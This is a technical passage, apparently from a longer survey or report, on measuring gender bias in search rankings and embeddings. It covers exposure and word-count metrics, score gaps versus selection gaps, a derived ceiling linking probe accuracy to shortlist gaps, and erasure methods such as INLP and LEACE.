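Singh and Joachims illustrate the problem with six applicants for a software engineering job. The three men have relevance 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78, and the three women 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75, where 0.77 means that 77% of employers would find the applicant relevant. Sorting by relevance puts the men first. The groups differ by 0.03 in average relevance, but their average exposure is 0.71 and 0.39, so the women get 45% less. (The paper's text says 30%, but its own weights give 45%.)

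Equal exposure would hardly reduce the ranking's usefulness to employers in this example. In a nearly identical version, Singh and Joachims computed the best ranking policy that gives both groups the same exposure, and a standard score for ranking quality fell from 3.8193 to 3.8031, or 0.4%. But they point out that the policy would stay the same if the women's relevance were 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, in which case about every second result would be nearly useless. Under their alternative norm, a group's exposure should be proportional to its average relevance. The original ranking is still unfair by this standard, because the men get about 1.75 times as much exposure per unit of relevance as the women.

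The size of an exposure gap depends on how far down the list readers are assumed to look. *Comparing Fair Ranking Metrics* (Raj and Ekstrand, 2020) describes four common sets of weights. One is the geometric set, which assumes that a fixed share of the remaining readers stops at each rank. If that share is half, the men in the ten-person list get 32 times the women's average exposure, compared with 1.8 times under the logarithmic weights.

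The result also depends on whether the auditor measures the difference or the ratio between two groups' exposure. *Properties of Group Fairness Metrics for Rankings* (2022) proves that under random ranking the difference averages zero, but the ratio does not average 1. With one man and one woman, the ratio is 0.63 or 1.58 depending on who comes first, and the average is 1.11. An auditor who averaged ratios over many queries would therefore find bias even if the rankings were random.

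No single ranking can give two equally good candidates equal exposure, because one has to come first. *Evaluating Stochastic Rankings with Expected Exposure* (2020) proposes averaging exposure over a distribution of rankings instead. This fits systems that slightly randomize their results. An embedding search normally returns the same order every time, so a candidate who ranks just below a near-equal for "engineer" does so for every recruiter who searches for that word. The gap between groups may still even out across many different queries.

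### Answers about women and answers about men

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues measure the performance gap mainly with NDCG@10, which scores the first ten results and gives more credit for relevant documents nearer the top. When a query has one relevant document, the score is 1 if that document comes first, 0.63 if it comes second, 0.29 if it comes tenth and 0 if it is outside the top ten. A retriever that always put the relevant document first for men and second for women would have a gap of 0.37.

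The norm here is that a search engine should serve the people asking the questions equally well. Under this norm, it doesn't matter whether women appear in the results as often as men, since a search for the first female prime minister of Finland should return a woman. A search engine could therefore have no performance gap and still rank every male engineer above every female one.

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues considered existing query sets for gender bias in search but built their own, NQ-gender. The existing sets are based on a different norm, that a query that mentions no gender should return equal amounts of male and female text.

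### Counting gendered words

That norm goes back to *Do Neural Ranking Models Intensify Gender Bias?* (Rekabsaz and Schedl, 2020), which measured the wording of retrieved passages. It used a list of 32 words for each gender, such as "she" and "woman" or "he" and "man". In the simpler version of the measure, a passage has a male magnitude of 1 if it contains any of the male words and 0 otherwise, and likewise for female. Rank Bias (RaB) is the average male magnitude of the top *t* passages minus their average female magnitude. Average Rank Bias (ARaB) is the average of RaB over the first passage, the first two, and so on up to *t*, so earlier passages count more. On the ten-person list, RaB over all ten results is zero, while ARaB is 0.65.

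Rekabsaz and Schedl ran 1,765 queries without gendered content on 8.8 million web passages to compare BM25, a keyword method, with six neural ranking models. All seven methods produced results skewed towards male wording. At a ranking cutoff of *t* = 10, the share of BM25's passages containing a male word was 3.9 percentage points higher than the share containing a female word. For BERT-Base the difference was 5.6 points. The skew was larger for the neural models than for BM25 in 92 of 96 comparisons.

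They also trained four of the models with and without ready-made word embeddings. Starting from those embeddings increased the male lean, or left it unchanged, in 53 of 64 comparisons. This suggests that bias may pass from embeddings into rankings, but the embeddings also made the models better at retrieval, and nobody measured how much gender information the embeddings contained.

The absolute numbers need some caution. The researchers drew their queries from those whose results leaned most strongly male or female, so typical queries would show smaller effects. They also did not correct for how much male wording the collection already contained. Other researchers still use the measures and queries, for example in *Controlling Gender Bias in Retrieval via a Backpack Architecture* (2025).

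A later comparison reversed the verdict on neural models. Abolghasemi, Azzopardi and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Bias in a Ranked List using Term-based Representations*, tested ten rankers built on pretrained language models, five of them dense retrievers. Almost all were significantly fairer than BM25. The researchers used two other measures based on gendered words:

- NFaiRR gives each passage a neutrality score, which is highest if the passage has few gendered words or an even mix, and averages these scores with more weight on the top ranks.
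- TExFAIR, their own measure, adds up the exposure of male and female words over the whole list, so a passage about a man can balance one about a woman.

NFaiRR and TExFAIR agreed only moderately, with correlations between 0.34 and 0.55 across queries. In a search over people, if each biography uses pronouns of only one gender, every biography has a neutrality score of zero, so every possible ranking scores zero under NFaiRR. TExFAIR would give the ten-person list about 0.70 out of 1 if the biographies were equally long and had the same number of pronouns.

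Some of the reversal may come from averaging over queries. RaB and ARaB are signed, so a male-leaning list for one query cancels a female-leaning list for another. Both lists score as unfair under NFaiRR and TExFAIR, and AbsBias, a measure from image search, avoids the cancellation by taking absolute values.

Word counts have a more basic weakness, which Mousavian, Aliannejadi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fair Rankings*, show with a passage about a nine-year-old patient who came to a clinic with "his mother". The passage is about a boy, but it has words of both genders, so a word count makes it neutral. They instead asked language models to label each passage male, female or neutral, and combined the labels into a measure called CWEx:

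$$\text{CWEx}=\alpha E_{\text{neutral}}-(1-\alpha)\,|E_{\text{male}}-E_{\text{female}}|.$$

Each *E* is the share of the list's total exposure that goes to passages with that label, and α is the weight given to neutral passages.

On an existing set of 708 documents, the best language-model labels agreed with human labels much better than NFaiRR's neutrality scores did (a Cohen's κ of 0.86 against 0.27, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The gap was smaller on 893 web passages that Mousavian and colleagues had people label (0.57 against 0.39). The model that scored 0.57 had one example in its prompt. Without the example, it scored 0.22, which is worse than counting words.

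The choice of α can change which ranker looks fairest. On 20 of Rekabsaz and Schedl's queries, MiniLM came first with α at 0.2 or 0.5, and BERT came first at 0.7. The published scores imply that the male and female shares of exposure in BERT's results differed by about 0.26 for an average query, but these differences mostly cancel out across queries, so the overall difference reported for BERT is 0.009. The scores also imply that neutral passages received about 60% of the exposure in BERT's results and 48% in BM25's. That would help explain why neural rankers do well on NFaiRR, which rewards neutral passages.

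All of this is only partly relevant to the recruiter's candidates, because gendered wording in search results is closer to a representational harm than to losing a place on a shortlist.

### When score gaps miss selection gaps

Instead of simulating shortlists, an auditor might compare average scores, expecting men to get more places if their biographies score higher than women's. Cyberey and colleagues tested whether this method works on ten language models with 1.1 billion to 70 billion parameters.

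In the first task, each model read a résumé and a job description and answered whether the candidate was a good fit. The candidate's score was the probability the model gave to "Yes". The researchers used four real job descriptions, and for each one GPT-3.5 wrote six résumés meant to have high, medium or low chances of success. The researchers then added names typical of eight groups, one for each combination of two genders and four racial or ethnic categories. In each of 1,800 rounds, they drew a pool of eight candidates, one from each group, and selected the *k* with the highest scores. White men were the reference group for every comparison.

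The second task was grading English essays from 1 to 5. The groups were first-language speakers and learners from ten Asian countries or territories. Each pool had ten essays, and the simulation ran for 1,200 rounds.

Cyberey and colleagues computed several bias measures from the scores for every combination of model, group and job or essay topic, then checked how well the measures correlated with the selection gaps. One measure, the average score gap, is the difference between two groups' mean scores. Two others, the earth mover's distance and the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measure how far apart the groups' score distributions are. Because these two don't show which group scored higher, the researchers compared them with the absolute value of the selection gap.

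| Measure | Résumés, all candidates | Résumés, qualified only | Essays, all candidates | Essays, qualified only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score gap | 0.13 | −0.02 | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| Earth mover's distance | −0.09 | −0.06 | 0.86 | 0.48 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | −0.19 | 0.48 | 0.79 | −0.19 |
| Rank-biserial correlation | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.89 |

In résumé screening, the average score gap was a poor predictor of selection gaps. Its correlation with them was 0.13, so it accounted for less than 2% of their variation. The correlation stayed between 0.13 and 0.19 as the quota rose from one place to five. When Cyberey and colleagues ranked the ten models by bias, the conventional measures often rated models with larger selection gaps as less biased than models with smaller ones. These measures also understated the harm to white women.

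They recommend the measure in the last row of the table, the rank-biserial correlation. It is calculated over all possible pairs of one candidate from group A and one from group B, as the share of pairs in which A's candidate ranks higher minus the share in which B's does. It ranges from −1 to 1, and the size of the gap between the two candidates' scores doesn't affect it.

Their explanation for the failure of averages is the shape of the score distributions. The essay grades were fairly symmetrical. The résumé scores were strongly skewed, with a long tail of low values and more extreme outliers than a normal distribution would have. Consider these invented scores:

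| Group | Scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.98, 0.98, 0.98, 0.98, 0.38 | 0.86 |
| Women | 0.94, 0.94, 0.94, 0.94, 0.54 | 0.86 |

Suppose a ranking contains five men and five women. Four of the men score slightly higher than every woman, but the fifth scores so low that the average score gap is zero. If there are four places, men get all of them. The rank-biserial correlation detects this advantage. The man ranks higher in 20 of the 25 possible pairs of a man and a woman, and the woman ranks higher in 5, so the correlation is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

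The rank-biserial correlation predicts unequal allocation well partly because it is computed from the same ranking that decides who gets a place. When one man and one woman compete for a single place, it equals the selection gap exactly. It summarizes a ranking well, but an auditor has to produce the ranking before computing it.

It can also fail when places are very scarce. Emelianov and colleagues analyse a model in which two groups have the same distribution of true quality and nobody's score is biased, but one group's scores are noisier, as could happen if the system had less data about that group. When fewer than half of the candidates get a place, members of the group with the more precise scores are less likely to get one, because fewer of them have very high scores by luck.

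Suppose true quality has a standard deviation of 1, one group's scores are exact, and the other's contain noise with a standard deviation of 1. With a cut-off 1.5 above the mean, 6.7% of the first group and 14.4% of the second pass. With a cut-off 3 above the mean, about 0.13% and 1.7% pass, a ratio of roughly one to thirteen. The average score gap and the rank-biserial correlation are zero in both cases. Cyberey and colleagues always selected at least a tenth of a pool of eight or ten candidates. LinkedIn's first stage can keep fewer than one document in a million, so its cut-off is much further out in the tail.

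Newer hiring studies also find that measuring scores and measuring decisions can give different results. In *Bias in the Tails* (2026), two language models, Gemma and GPT-4o-mini, summarised the same résumés under names from eight groups and also scored summaries. When they scored only the evaluative part of a summary, changing the name barely changed the median score, but it flipped many decisions when the pass mark was in the middle of the scale. No group lost out consistently, so this was instability more than a selection gap.

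Differences in scores can also disappear once a system makes decisions. In *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), different required qualifications had distinguishable effects on a candidate's score in 39 of 56 combinations of job and model. When the models gave yes-or-no decisions, the number dropped to 15.

The selection procedure also matters. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) evaluated 18 language models both when they compared candidates directly and when they scored candidates and then drew up a shortlist. The average disparity between groups was nearly the same (0.065 for direct comparison and 0.063 for shortlisting), but the deviation from the ideal result was 0.201 for direct comparison and 0.702 for shortlisting.

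This gives an auditor less reason to expect that a probe can predict the recruiter's shortlist. The ranking is made directly from the scores, yet the average score gap missed most of the unequal allocation in résumé screening. Gender information in the embeddings affects the shortlist less directly, since it must change the similarity scores for "engineer" enough to move people across the cut-off.

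But Cyberey and colleagues studied chat models' answers, and similarity scores from an embedding model may be distributed quite differently. If those scores are closer to symmetrical, the essay results are the better guide, and average gaps in similarity could be informative. The auditor can check this by running a few hundred realistic queries and plotting the scores, although counting who made the top *k* would then take little extra work.

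## What extractability can and cannot imply about a ranking

A linear probe guesses a candidate's gender by multiplying the embedding by a set of weights and checking whether the result exceeds a threshold. The recruiter's search picks its shortlist the same way, with the query's vector as the weights and the last shortlisted candidate's result as the threshold. This shared arithmetic lets us work out what a probe's score can imply about a ranking. The derivation below is original, apart from the named published theorems.

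### Splitting the score

Draw a line from the average embedding of the women's biographies to the average embedding of the men's, and let *u* be a vector of length 1 along it. Every embedding then splits into a part along *u* and a part at right angles to it. For a biography *d* and a query *q*,

$$f(d)=g_d\,u+r_d,\qquad f(q)=c\,u+r_q.$$

Parts at right angles add nothing to each other's dot product, so the score is

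$$s(q,d)=c\,g_d+r_q\cdot r_d.$$

The first term is the contribution of the gender direction, and the second covers everything else that makes a biography match the query. If two biographies are identical except that one has *g* = +δ and the other has *g* = −δ, their scores differ by 2*c*δ.

A probe's success depends on δ relative to how much *g* varies among men and among women, not on the query. The score gap also depends on *c*, which differs from query to query. In a single embedding model, *c* could be positive for "engineer", negative for "nurse" and close to zero for "accountant".

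In the following example, half the candidates are men. The gender component averages 0.1 for men and −0.1 for women. The second term of the score has the same distribution for both groups, with a standard deviation of 0.02. All distributions are normal, and the top 10% of candidates make the shortlist.

| Noise in the gender component | *c* | Probe accuracy | Men shortlisted | Women shortlisted |
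|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0 | over 99.99% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 0.02 | 0.01 | over 99.99% | 10.9% | 9.1% |
| 0.02 | 0.05 | over 99.99% | 14.2% | 5.8% |
| 0.02 | 0.2 | over 99.99% | 19.8% | 0.2% |
| 0.2 | 0.05 | 69% | 13.8% | 6.2% |

The first four rows describe the same stored vectors, so any probe must perform equally well on all four, yet the shortlists range from perfectly even to almost entirely male. With *c* = 0.05, women's selection rate is 41% of men's, about half of what the four-fifths rule requires. In the last row, the noise is ten times as large and the probe is much less accurate, but the shortlist barely changes. The noise is multiplied by *c* before it enters the ranking score, so it adds little to the existing spread.

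A query can reach a value of 0.05 without being strongly gendered. A random unit vector in 768 dimensions typically has a component of about 0.036 along any given line. Real query vectors aren't random, so the auditor should measure *c*, which requires only the query's embedding and the two group averages.

As Hai and Li found, the accuracy of near-perfect probes also doesn't reflect differences in the distance between the groups. In the first four rows, doubling δ would double the score gap without visibly changing the probe's accuracy. Compression might reflect some of the difference, but it contains no information about *c*.

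### A ceiling on the selection gap

High extractability doesn't imply a large gap, but low extractability does limit how large the gap can be. The shortlist consists of everyone whose score exceeds some cut-off *t*, and the rule *f*(*q*)·*f*(*d*) > *t* is a linear classifier of the biography's embedding. An auditor could use it to guess gender by calling everyone on the shortlist a man and everyone else a woman. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on men and its accuracy on women, would be

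$$\text{BA}=\tfrac12\big[P(\text{selected}\mid\text{man})+1-P(\text{selected}\mid\text{woman})\big]=\tfrac12(1+\text{gap}_k).$$

No linear rule can beat the best one, whose balanced accuracy is BA*, and therefore

$$|\text{gap}_k|\le 2\,\text{BA}^*-1.$$

If the search favours women, the auditor swaps the two guesses and gets the same limit. This limit holds for every possible query. The worst query is the one whose vector matches the weights of the best probe.

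The ceiling is 98 percentage points at a balanced accuracy of 99%, which rules out almost nothing, and 10 points at a balanced accuracy of 55%. If linear probes on the embeddings alone were as accurate as the classifiers of Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys, the ceilings would be 94 to 99 points for full biographies and 49 to 60 points for biographies without names, pronouns and titles.

The ceiling is even less useful for short lists. If men and women are equally numerous and 10% of all candidates get a place, the gap can't exceed 20 points whatever the embeddings contain, so the ceiling adds nothing until balanced accuracy drops below 60%. Even at 55%, the selection rates could be 15% for one gender and 5% for the other, which clearly violates the four-fifths rule. To guarantee compliance with that rule when 10% are selected, the auditor would need to show that no linear classifier exceeds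 51.1% balanced accuracy.

The ceiling extends to exposure, because a candidate in third place is in the top 3, the top 4 and every longer list. If *v*ₖ is the attention that rank *k* receives, falling to zero after the last of the *n* candidates, then

$$\text{exposure gap}=\sum_{k=1}^{n}(v_k-v_{k+1})\,\text{gap}_k.$$

For the list with five men above five women, the sum is 0.27, which matches the difference between the average exposures of 0.59 and 0.32. Attention falls with rank, so none of the weights is negative, and they add up to *v*₁. With the usual logarithmic discount, *v*₁ is 1, so an exposure gap can't exceed the ceiling on selection gaps. By the same reasoning, the rank-biserial correlation that Cyberey and colleagues recommend is at most 2 × the best linear probe's AUC − 1.

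BA* describes the best possible linear rule over a large population of biographies, and a trained probe may perform worse, which makes the estimated ceiling too low. The ceiling is useless within one small collection because, with 3,072 numbers per embedding, some linear rule can almost always separate the men from the women in a set of 3,000 biographies, even if the gender labels are random. An auditor therefore has to estimate the ceiling on held-out texts and allow for chance differences in any particular shortlist. If the system ranks by cosine similarity, the auditor should scale the vectors to length 1 before training the probe. The ceiling does not apply to LinkedIn's first-stage score, which includes popularity and network distance, or to a later model that processes the text again.

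### Guarantees for unknown customers

Researchers on fair representations wanted this kind of guarantee before dense retrieval became common. They transform the data once and, according to *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021), hope that anyone can then train any predictor on the result without worrying about introducing unfairness. Zemel and colleagues (2013) designed a training objective that included both group fairness and individual fairness, which requires that similar people get similar treatment. McNamara and colleagues (2017) separated the concerns of the data's producer, its user and a regulator.

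Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, describe both of these as forerunners and consider a data owner who sells representations to vendors with unknown goals. A company that sells an embedding model is in much the same position. The owner trains an encoder against an adversary, a second network trained to predict the sensitive attribute from the encoder's output. Madras and colleagues prove that for any yes-or-no decision based on the representation, two groups' rates of positive decisions differ by at most 2 × BA − 1, where BA is the best adversary's balanced accuracy. Their adversary can be any kind of classifier, but a linear one is enough here because a search cut-off is linear.

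The theorem's upper limit on the gap is what an adversarial vendor, who sets out to discriminate, could achieve. An indifferent vendor only wants accurate predictions. A recruiter who types "engineer" is presumably indifferent, and the theorem gives no lower limit on the gap such a recruiter will get.

A nonlinear erasure method provides numbers to check against the ceiling. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) reduced how accurately a classifier could recognise race in embeddings from DeepMoji, a model trained on tweets, and then measured the demographic-parity gap of a sentiment classifier. The four columns on the right differ in how unevenly the data paired race with sentiment, from a 50% split to an 80% split. The ceilings are not from the paper and assume racial groups of equal size.

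| Race accuracy | Ceiling | 50% split | 60% split | 70% split | 80% split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.50 | 0.067 | 0.103 | 0.290 | 0.229 |
| 65% | 0.30 | 0.028 | 0.033 | 0.085 | 0.020 |
| 55% | 0.10 | 0.024 | 0.060 | 0.065 | 0.067 |

Every gap is below its ceiling, most by a wide margin. But when race accuracy went from 65% to 55%, the gap grew in two of the four columns, so lowering the ceiling doesn't always lower the gap. At the 80% split, the erasure also reduced sentiment accuracy from 72.4% to 57.8%.

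### Two ways to erase gender

A removal test needs a way to delete gender from the embeddings. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced a common method for this, iterative nullspace projection (INLP):

1. Train a linear classifier to predict gender from the embeddings.
2. Remove from every embedding its component along the classifier's weight vector. The classifier now gives everyone the same answer.
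3. Train a new classifier on what remains, remove its direction too, and repeat until no new classifier beats guessing the more common gender.

Each round removes one dimension from the embeddings. Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds on GloVe word vectors. A linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-associated from female-associated words fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network still reached 85.0%. The method aims only to stop linear classifiers. *Shielded Representations* (2023) extends the idea by using a neural classifier's gradients in place of a linear classifier's weights.

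INLP's stopping rule can miss gender information when one gender dominates. Suppose 85% of the subjects are men, as in the Wikipedia biographies, and a search selects 90% of the men and 50% of the women. Guessing that everyone selected is a man and everyone else is a woman would be 84% accurate. Always guessing "man" would be 85% accurate, so the data would pass the rule despite a selection gap of 40 points. Balanced accuracy, which is 70% here, avoids the problem.

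The second method, least-squares concept erasure or LEACE, needs only one step. *LEACE* (2023) proves that no linear classifier can improve on a constant guess, under any convex loss function, exactly when all groups have the same average embedding. (Logistic regression's loss is convex. Plain accuracy isn't a convex loss, which matters below.) The method makes the averages equal while changing the embeddings as little as possible in mean squared distance:

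$$r(x)=x-W^{+}PW(x-\mu).$$

Here μ is the overall average. *W* rescales the embeddings so that they vary equally in all directions, *P* picks out the direction in which the rescaled group averages differ, and *W*⁺ undoes the rescaling. For two genders, LEACE removes one dimension.

For search, the guarantee means that men and women have the same average score for every query. This holds exactly only on the data used to fit the eraser. On new data, according to He and colleagues, the remaining squared difference grows with the number of dimensions and shrinks with the number of fitting examples, so a company whose vectors have many dimensions needs many labelled examples.

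Removing fewer dimensions also makes a removal test easier to interpret. In a test of erasing part-of-speech information from BERT embeddings, 20 rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions and still left some of the information, while LEACE removed 17 dimensions. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) compared 35 rounds of INLP with one projection along the difference between the group averages. The two methods gave similar protection against linear classifiers, but the single projection changed fewer of the words' nearest neighbours. In a search engine the nearest neighbours are the results, so a method that changes them more than necessary could change a gap for reasons unrelated to gender.

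### Equal averages and unequal tails

Equal average scores don't guarantee equal selection rates. Suppose scores for "engineer" average 0 in both groups, with a standard deviation of 1 for women and 1.2 for men. A cut-off of 2 selects 2.3% of the women and 4.8% of the men. A cut-off of 3 selects 0.13% and 0.62%, so the ratio of the men's rate to the women's grows from about two to more than four. LEACE would leave these scores unchanged, because the averages already match.

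The paper calls its guarantee "statistical parity" but defines the term by the average output of a linear predictor. An employer who reads the term as equal selection rates would be mistaken.

A standard probe can miss this kind of inequality. In the earlier example of five men and five women competing for four places, both groups' scores averaged 0.86, but men took all four places. A logistic regression fitted to those scores would give everyone a 50% chance of being a man, yet a cut-off at 0.96 identifies the gender of nine of the ten correctly. An auditor who put the regression's 50% into the formula for the ceiling would conclude that no gap was possible, when the actual gap was 80 points. The ceiling is correct only when BA* is the best result of any linear cut-off, which logistic regression doesn't necessarily find.

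*Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) proves that a yes-or-no linear decision can't reveal an erased attribute, provided the erasure also protects against classifiers whose outputs take only two values. This condition is stronger than requiring both groups to have the same average. The paper also constructs an example with one cluster of points in each quadrant of a plane, where a classifier with four output classes recovers the attribute. In a version of this example for search, suppose half the men are at (1, 1) and half at (−1, −1), while half the women are at (1, −1) and half at (−1, 1). Both groups average (0, 0). A query at (1, 1) gives half the men a score of 2, the other half a score of −2, and every woman a score of 0. If men and women are equally numerous, the top quarter of the ranking is entirely male.

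Some evidence from classifiers suggests that, in practice, decisions can differ between men and women even when their average embeddings are equal. The LEACE paper predicted professions from BERT embeddings of the Bias in Bios biographies and compared how often the classifier correctly recognised the men and women in each profession. The root-mean-square gap across professions was 0.198 before gender information was erased from the embeddings and 0.084 afterwards. When the profession classifier was retrained on the erased embeddings, the gap rose to 0.158, although the average embeddings of men and women were still equal.

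### Reading a removal test

In a dense retriever, the auditor can erase gender from queries and documents alike, as Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues do with INLP. If *P* is the projection, the score becomes

$$s_P(q,d)=P f(q)\cdot P f(d).$$

INLP's projections are orthogonal, so applying *P* to the documents alone would give the same scores as applying it to both queries and documents. The projection removes the term *c g*, so any remaining gap must come from the rest of the vector. An auditor can also intervene before the model finishes computing the vector, for instance on attention heads that carry gender information.

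If the gap disappears, gender information may have caused the gap, but the projection could also have damaged the search. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues checked for this with gender-neutral queries, whose results should stay as good as before. The LEACE paper used another control, deleting the same number of randomly chosen dimensions. Without such a control, a gap that closes because the ranking has become nearly random looks like a success.

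If a gap between women and men remains in the ranking after linear erasure, its cause is still unclear. Erasure equalises the groups' average embeddings but leaves nonlinear gender information and unequal tails in place, and the women's biographies may describe fewer projects. The auditor does learn that equalising the averages won't fix the shortlist.

The decomposition also explains how a removal test can succeed in every model while a comparison across models finds no relationship between extractability and the gap. If ten retrievers had the same δ and noise but different values of *c* for "engineer", their gaps would differ, and deleting the gender direction would close all of them. But probes would give the same result for all ten, so extractability could not predict which model was worst.

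### Gaps that the ceiling does not cover

The ceiling applies to a single query with one cut-off for two groups of candidates. A performance gap is a difference between queries, each with its own relevant and competing documents. If the articles about women in a collection are shorter or less informative, queries about women will get worse answers even when nobody can recover gender from any vector. Extractability therefore sets no limit on this gap, and in the Contriever experiment of Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues, the gap remained after gender was removed.

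Gaps among equally relevant candidates can also exceed the ceiling. In the earlier collection, where 80% of the men and 30% of the women are engineers, a search that shortlisted every female engineer and 37.5% of the male engineers would select 30% of each gender. The overall gap would be zero, but the gap among engineers would be 62.5 percentage points.

To limit this second gap, the auditor has to probe engineers separately. Madras and colleagues prove a similar result, that an adversary also given the true label limits the combined difference in false positives and false negatives. Ravfogel and colleagues warn that gender can remain recoverable among, say, nurses even when the dataset as a whole is protected. In some experiments they therefore trained each round's INLP classifier on people from one randomly chosen profession.

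He and colleagues prove that when an attribute is associated with the task, a linear score cannot have equal group averages both overall and within each task category unless its average is the same in every category. In the engineer example, 80% of the men and 30% of the women are engineers, and the rest are teachers. Suppose engineers score *D* higher than teachers on average, for both genders. If gender made no difference within each occupation, the men's overall average would be (0.8 − 0.3)*D* = 0.5*D* higher because more of them are engineers. LEACE makes the overall averages equal, so female engineers score 0.5*D* higher than male engineers on average. The same shift moves female teachers' average score halfway towards that of male engineers, which makes the search worse at ranking engineers above teachers.

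TC-LEACE, a variant of LEACE proposed by He and colleagues, equalises the genders' average embeddings within each task category but keeps the overall difference that comes from the categories themselves. It removes at most two dimensions when task and gender each have two values. Fitting it requires labels for both task and gender, though applying it requires no task labels. In a search engine, every query defines its own task, so an eraser fitted for engineers is not guaranteed to work in a search for accountants.

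Equal selection rates reproduce the pool's imbalance. If 800 of 1,000 candidates are men and the search selects 10% of each group, the shortlist has 80 men and 20 women. The selection gap is zero, but anyone who wants equal numbers will call the result biased. Kong, Yuan and colleagues (2023) use equal numbers as their standard for image search in *Mitigating Test-Time Bias for Fair Image Retrieval*. They point out that if image embeddings are independent of gender, the similarity score for any fixed query is too, so the results will tend to mirror the gender balance of the collection. Their experiments also showed this. Even embeddings from which no probe could recover gender would therefore fail this standard when the collection is unbalanced.

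## What classifiers and coreference systems showed

Researchers on fair classification treated recoverable gender as a form of bias well before anyone tested its effect on search. According to *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (2018), the benefits of a fair representation depend on how thoroughly its designer removes associations with the protected attribute. The guarantee in *Learning Fair Representations via an Adversarial Framework* (2019) covers any later model that meets a smoothness condition, as long as the representation blocks information about the attribute. A top-*k* cut-off doesn't meet that condition, because a tiny change in score can move a candidate off the shortlist. *Contrastive Learning for Fair Representations* (2021) used a single score, with half the weight on accuracy, a quarter on the gap between groups in the classifier's results, and a quarter on how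 badly linear probes failed to recover the attribute. A model could therefore improve its score by making the attribute harder to recover, even if its decisions stayed the same.

Research on word embeddings relied on association tests in a similar way. WEAT was designed to show that word vectors reproduce associations psychologists had measured in people. Other researchers later used it to predict bias in applications, after what Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues call "a somewhat muddy logical journey". In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, they counted 34 conference papers since January 2020 that used WEAT or its sentence-level version.

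### Word associations and application bias

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues tested whether WEAT scores track bias in applications. They made some embeddings less biased and others more biased to get many levels of bias. One method removed selected sentences from the training text, and another moved chosen words closer together or further apart after training. They then trained an application on each set of frozen embeddings and compared the application's bias with the embeddings' WEAT score.

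One application was coreference resolution, working out which person a pronoun refers to. The test set, WinoBias, contains sentences such as "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients", each paired with a version that swaps the pronoun's gender. A biased system makes more mistakes when the pronoun goes against the stereotype. The other application was detecting hate speech in English and Spanish.

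Across hundreds of trained models, no correlation held in all conditions. In coreference, the two measures had a moderate positive correlation with word2vec embeddings but not with fastText, which builds word vectors from parts of words. In English hate speech detection, WEAT correlated positively with the gap in recall (the share of hateful tweets detected) when the researchers altered the trained vectors, but negatively when they altered the training text. The Spanish results showed no positive correlation overall. The direction of bias could also depend on the embedding method. Before any alteration, the English detector's precision with fastText was 10 points higher for tweets targeting men than for tweets targeting women, but with word2vec it was 4 points lower.

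Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, objected that earlier comparisons had used WEAT and WinoBias to measure different stereotypes. The usual WEAT word lists cover careers and family, or mathematics and the arts, while WinoBias covers occupations. Katô and Miyao took their word lists from WinoBias itself and repeated the comparison on 45 sets of embeddings. With these lists, WEAT's correlation with coreference bias was between 0.83 and 0.91, compared with −0.22 to 0.11 with the standard lists.

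This is strong evidence that mismatched measures can hide a relationship, but the test favoured WEAT because Katô and Miyao also used the WinoBias lists, with similar words added, to alter the embeddings. The embeddings therefore differed mainly in the associations that both measures detect. Matching the lists helped little with hate speech, where the correlations for gender and race ranged from −0.23 to 0.33. They suggest this may be because a hateful word does not by itself make a tweet hate speech, so the application depends on much more than the vectors of a few words.

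Even in coreference, embeddings with a matched WEAT score of zero produced a gap of about 0.1 in F1, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1. For this reason, Katô and Miyao warn against replacing the application test with WEAT.

### Debiasing that a new layer undoes

Orgad and colleagues reversed the experiment and replaced the association test with a probe. They debiased an application's training data and checked whether gender became harder to extract from the model. The model was RoBERTa with a linear classification layer on top, which they fine-tuned (trained further) to predict occupations from the Bias in Bios biographies. They used the original data and three altered versions:

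- *Scrubbing* removes first names and gendered words.
- *Subsampling* drops biographies until each occupation has as many women as men.
- *Oversampling* repeats biographies of the rarer gender instead.

They trained ten models on each version and measured compression, the extractability score, on the vectors that the classification layer receives. One of their outcome measures was the true-positive gap, the difference between the shares of women and men in an occupation whom the model classifies correctly. This gap can be summarised by its correlation, across occupations, with the percentage of women in each. A correlation of 0.76 means that the model tends to favour whichever gender dominates an occupation. The sufficiency gap measures how much the true occupations of women and men differ when the model has predicted the same occupation for them.

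Subsampling lowered the true-positive correlation from 0.76 to 0.32 with no loss of accuracy. But compression hardly changed, so Orgad and colleagues froze each RoBERTa model and retrained only its classification layer, this time on the original biographies.

| Training data | Compression | True-positive correlation | After retraining | Sufficiency gap | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
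| Original | 4.12 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 9.45 | 9.70 |
| Oversampled | 8.52 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 8.32 | 10.91 |
| Subsampled | 3.57 | 0.32 | 0.70 | 1.22 | 8.37 |
| Scrubbed | 1.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 4.93 | 5.24 |

Most of the bias that subsampling had removed came back. Orgad and colleagues call this kind of debiasing superficial because it changed the classification layer but left usable gender information in the embeddings. Compression helped predict the return of bias. The scrubbed models had the lowest compression and regained the least bias, while the oversampled models had the highest compression and ended up the most biased on both measures in the table.

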